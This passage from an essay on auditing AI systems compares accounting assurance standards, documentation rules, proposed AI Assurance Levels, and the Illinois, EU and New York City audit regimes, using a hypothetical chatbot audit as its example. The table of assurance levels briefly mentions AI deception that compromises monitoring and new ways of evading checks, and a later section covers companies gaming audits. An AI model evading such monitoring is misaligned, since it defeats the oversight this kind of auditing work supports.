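Team A could instead publish what it found and let readers draw their own conclusions. The IAASB does not count two kinds of work like this as assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out steps the parties have agreed on and reports the results. In consulting, the practitioner typically writes a narrative report for the client's use. An exploratory audit is closer to consulting, because nobody can agree on the steps before seeing the first answers.

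This is the most honest use of Team A's early work, but officials in other states would have to judge whether the findings matter to them. The company could also advertise that its chatbot had been "independently audited", which would be true but would suggest a verdict that Team A never gave. The team can make such advertising harder by stating on the first page that it offers no opinion on whether the chatbot is fit for use.

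Another possibility is to certify the auditors. An outside body could check that Team A keeps session sheets, versions its codebook and has somebody debrief its testers, then license it to do audits. A licence would help the agency choose an auditor, but it would not be evidence about the chatbot, and a careful team can still miss a fault.

Team A can combine these options. Under the IAASB's rules, a report can give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, at different levels of assurance, as long as it keeps those conclusions apart from other findings. A practitioner can also give assurance on a single aspect if only that aspect has suitable criteria. Team A could give reasonable assurance on the failure rate for helpline questions, describe the delays separately without an opinion, and state that it did not test advice on missed payments. The danger is that the company may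 choose which aspects the certificate covers. The IAASB suggests considering whether there are more significant matters that the organisation isn't reporting on, and officials reading Team A's certificate should do the same.

### A file that a stranger can follow

Financial auditors also change their plans as they learn, and US regulators address this by requiring records. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on December 15, 2026, an audit file must enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the work, its results and the conclusions. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. ISAE 3000 has a similar test.

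Several of the detailed rules suit exploratory work. Auditors must record significant changes in their view of the risks and what they did in response. A session sheet and a versioned codebook contain much of this. Auditors must also keep information that contradicts their final conclusions. A team member who disagrees with a conclusion should document the disagreement, so the caseworker's view of the six disputed answers belongs in the file. If auditors test a sample, their records must let a reader identify the items. The PCAOB's example is a sample of every 40th invoice, starting with number 452.

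The file closes within 14 days of the report's release. After that, auditors can't delete anything, and any addition needs a date, a name and a reason. They must keep the file for seven years. If the records don't show that somebody did the work, an oral explanation alone isn't enough to prove it.

*AS 1215* doesn't apply to AI audits, but Team A could adopt it as a standard for its own file. The experienced reader would need to know benefits as well as auditing, so a software tester who knows nothing about benefits wouldn't be suitable. The rule also requires less than reproducibility, since a reader can follow every step and still think the conclusion is wrong.

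### Predefined criteria and a free hand

Accountants have long-established principles to audit against, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors of the most advanced AI lack sufficiently detailed, universally accepted criteria. In their January 2026 proposal for such audits, they say each audit should apply predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety and security. This seems to conflict with their recommendation that auditors choose their own methods, metrics and criteria for success, and adjust the scope as issues emerge.

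Part of the conflict disappears because the second demand restricts the company's choices rather than the auditor's. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do more than confirm results on tests that the company selected. An auditor can set the criteria independently and still fix them before seeing the results, and the proposal recommends pre-registration for this purpose.

They also want lasting goals with practices that can change. In Team A's case, the goal would be that advice should not cause people to lose benefits, and versions 1 and 2 would be successive tests for it. This is sensible, but two graders can't apply such a broad goal consistently, so a certificate would still depend on the specific criterion, which changed between versions.

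Changing the scope is harder to reconcile with pre-registration, because a registered plan can't cover an issue that nobody anticipated. The auditor can either write a second, dated plan for the new issue and collect fresh evidence, or report the issue without an opinion. A pre-registered audit can therefore change its scope if it has time to carry out the second plan. Team A has ten working days and may not freeze its codebook until the end of the eighth, which leaves two days for everything else.

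Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much to trust an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Basis for the conclusion | What could still escape | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Programming-interface access to several versions; the company's word on much else | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
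| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's workings, internal records, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; faults in systems not sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

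They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January, they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible.

The levels mainly describe how well auditors could detect errors and deception across a whole company. They don't measure the strength of each finding. Team A wouldn't reach AAL-1 because it used only the public website. But its failure rate for helpline questions could be better supported than many claims in an AAL-2 report. The levels' names could also confuse readers, because an accountant can give "limited assurance" on a narrow claim without any of the access that AAL-1 involves, and the IAASB has no "moderate" level.

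Under the proposal, a certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate if any of them changed materially. Such a certificate suits a chatbot better than one valid for a year, but Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

### What Illinois, the EU and Congress ask for

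Illinois was the first US state to require audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From January 1, 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year. New York City has required independent audits of hiring software since 2023, so the law firm DLA Piper's (2026) description of the Illinois act as the country's only AI law with a third-party audit requirement can be true only of laws on advanced models.

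The Illinois auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report on new models. The auditor doesn't certify that a model is safe. The criteria are fixed in advance, as certification requires, but the developer sets many of them because it writes the framework and chooses its own risk thresholds. A company with a lenient framework could therefore pass.

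Exploratory testing could still matter, because the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer publicly claims that its model can't help with a certain kind of attack, and an auditor exploring freely finds that it can, the finding is relevant to compliance. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would also need to find out what the developer knew.

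The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any. It also lets a developer restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, and stop the auditor from keeping or removing materials. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but if applied strictly they could prevent an auditor from compiling a file that would pass the PCAOB's test. The report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a model is in use plus five years, but this duty does not cover the auditor's working papers. A second auditor could therefore find a signed conclusion with little evidence behind it. The auditor should negotiate for the working papers to stay in a secure room on the developer's premises, where a later reviewer could read them.

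In Europe, the main text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). METR's (2025) outline for a company safety framework, based on the Code, includes scientific standards for "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Roughly, a result has internal validity if it is sound for the test as run, and external validity if it also holds outside the test. The outline also lists open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so developers are expected both to explore and to produce results that others can reproduce.

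These standards apply to developers' evaluations of their own models and don't lead to a certificate. The Code calls for independent outside evaluators, but according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, developers can claim an exemption if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

No US federal law requires such audits yet. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. It would be certifying the auditors, but officials would still have to decide what the auditors should test against. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the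 federal audit requirements were at least equivalent.

Congress could instead require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. That approval would effectively be a certificate, so whoever granted it would need criteria that a company could contest.

### New York City's fixed metric

New York City has tried fixing the metric in law. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check those tools for bias every year, and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

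The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Every auditor uses the same formula, and anyone with the data can check the arithmetic. This is an improvement over reports in which each auditor chooses a different measure of fairness.

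It is less clear that the ratios make the *tools* comparable. Suppose two employers use the same tool. The women who apply to the first have more relevant experience than the men, while the men and women who apply to the second have similar experience. The tool could have a ratio of 1.0 at the first employer and 0.75 at the second even if it assesses applicants the same way at both. The ratio of 1.0 could also hide a bias against the first employer's better-qualified women. In the terms Chouldechova and colleagues used for attack success rates, the ratios are the same kind of quantity, but they may be poor measurements of how fairly a tool works.

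The audits also miss anything outside the formula. *Null Compliance* avoids the phrase "bias audit" because these audits measure one type of bias and cover only race and gender. A tool that rejected older applicants, or anyone with a gap in their employment history, could have perfect ratios. An exploratory auditor might find such a fault by submitting invented applications that differ in one detail, but the law doesn't require this kind of test.

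The law applies only where the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, according to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm. Employers who make sure that human managers play that role can properly say they aren't covered. So if an employer has published no audit, an applicant can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

The New York State Comptroller then checked how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the December 2025 review and found the city's compliance reviews inaccurate. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem and the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances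 of potential non-compliance.

The two counts don't show how many companies broke the law. The 17 were *potential* violations, and one company could account for several. The gap between the counts isn't evidence against the formula either, because the Comptroller checked whether companies had complied and didn't recalculate their impact ratios. Still, DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Two public bodies applied the same law to the same companies and reached very different counts, even though the law fixes its central metric. The formula doesn't determine which companies the law covers or whether each has done enough, so people still had to judge both.

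### Box-ticking and client pressure

Brundage and colleagues warn that if standards are too rigid, auditors tick boxes and miss the real risks, and companies optimise for the test. They also warn that overly flexible standards lead companies to shop for a favourable opinion and auditors to cut corners.

A fixed metric helps protect an auditor from pressure by the client. A company that dislikes a ratio of 0.75 can dispute the data but not the formula, whereas it can argue at length about whether an answer would discourage a claimant. This protection matters in Illinois, where developers choose and pay their own auditors. The Act forbids payment that depends on the result, but auditors may still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and call for urgent research into other ways to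 pay auditors.

Discretion also makes the audit harder for the company to game. If the benefits company knows that any answer mentioning state rules will pass, it can pass by adding a sentence about them to every reply. It is harder to prepare for a caseworker who might ask about anything.

The two dangers arise at different points, so auditors need more discretion at some stages than at others. They should have wide discretion over where to look, because a predictable search is easy to game, but almost none over how to count once the confirmatory phase begins, because a company then has the most to gain from a small change in the counting rule. An auditor under pressure could still search where there is little to find, and no fixed formula would expose this.

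Somebody therefore has to check the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. Much of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, to limit capture. They suggest the overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access, and researchers could measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Repeating one AAL-1 audit in ten, chosen at random, would add roughly 10% to the total cost, or an average of $30,000 to $60,000 per audit.

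The overseer would have to interpret differences between auditors carefully. If a second auditor regrades Team A's 150 answers under version 2 and gets 15 failures instead of six, Team A should explain the difference. But if the second auditor searches freely and finds different faults, Team A may have done nothing wrong, since even the same automated investigator found one planted fault in only half of its runs. Punishing auditors for such differences would push them all toward the same safe, predictable search. However, an overseer that ignored the differences couldn't tell whether an auditor had been unlucky or lazy. It could get better evidence by occasionally sending auditors a system with a planted fault, without telling them which system it was.
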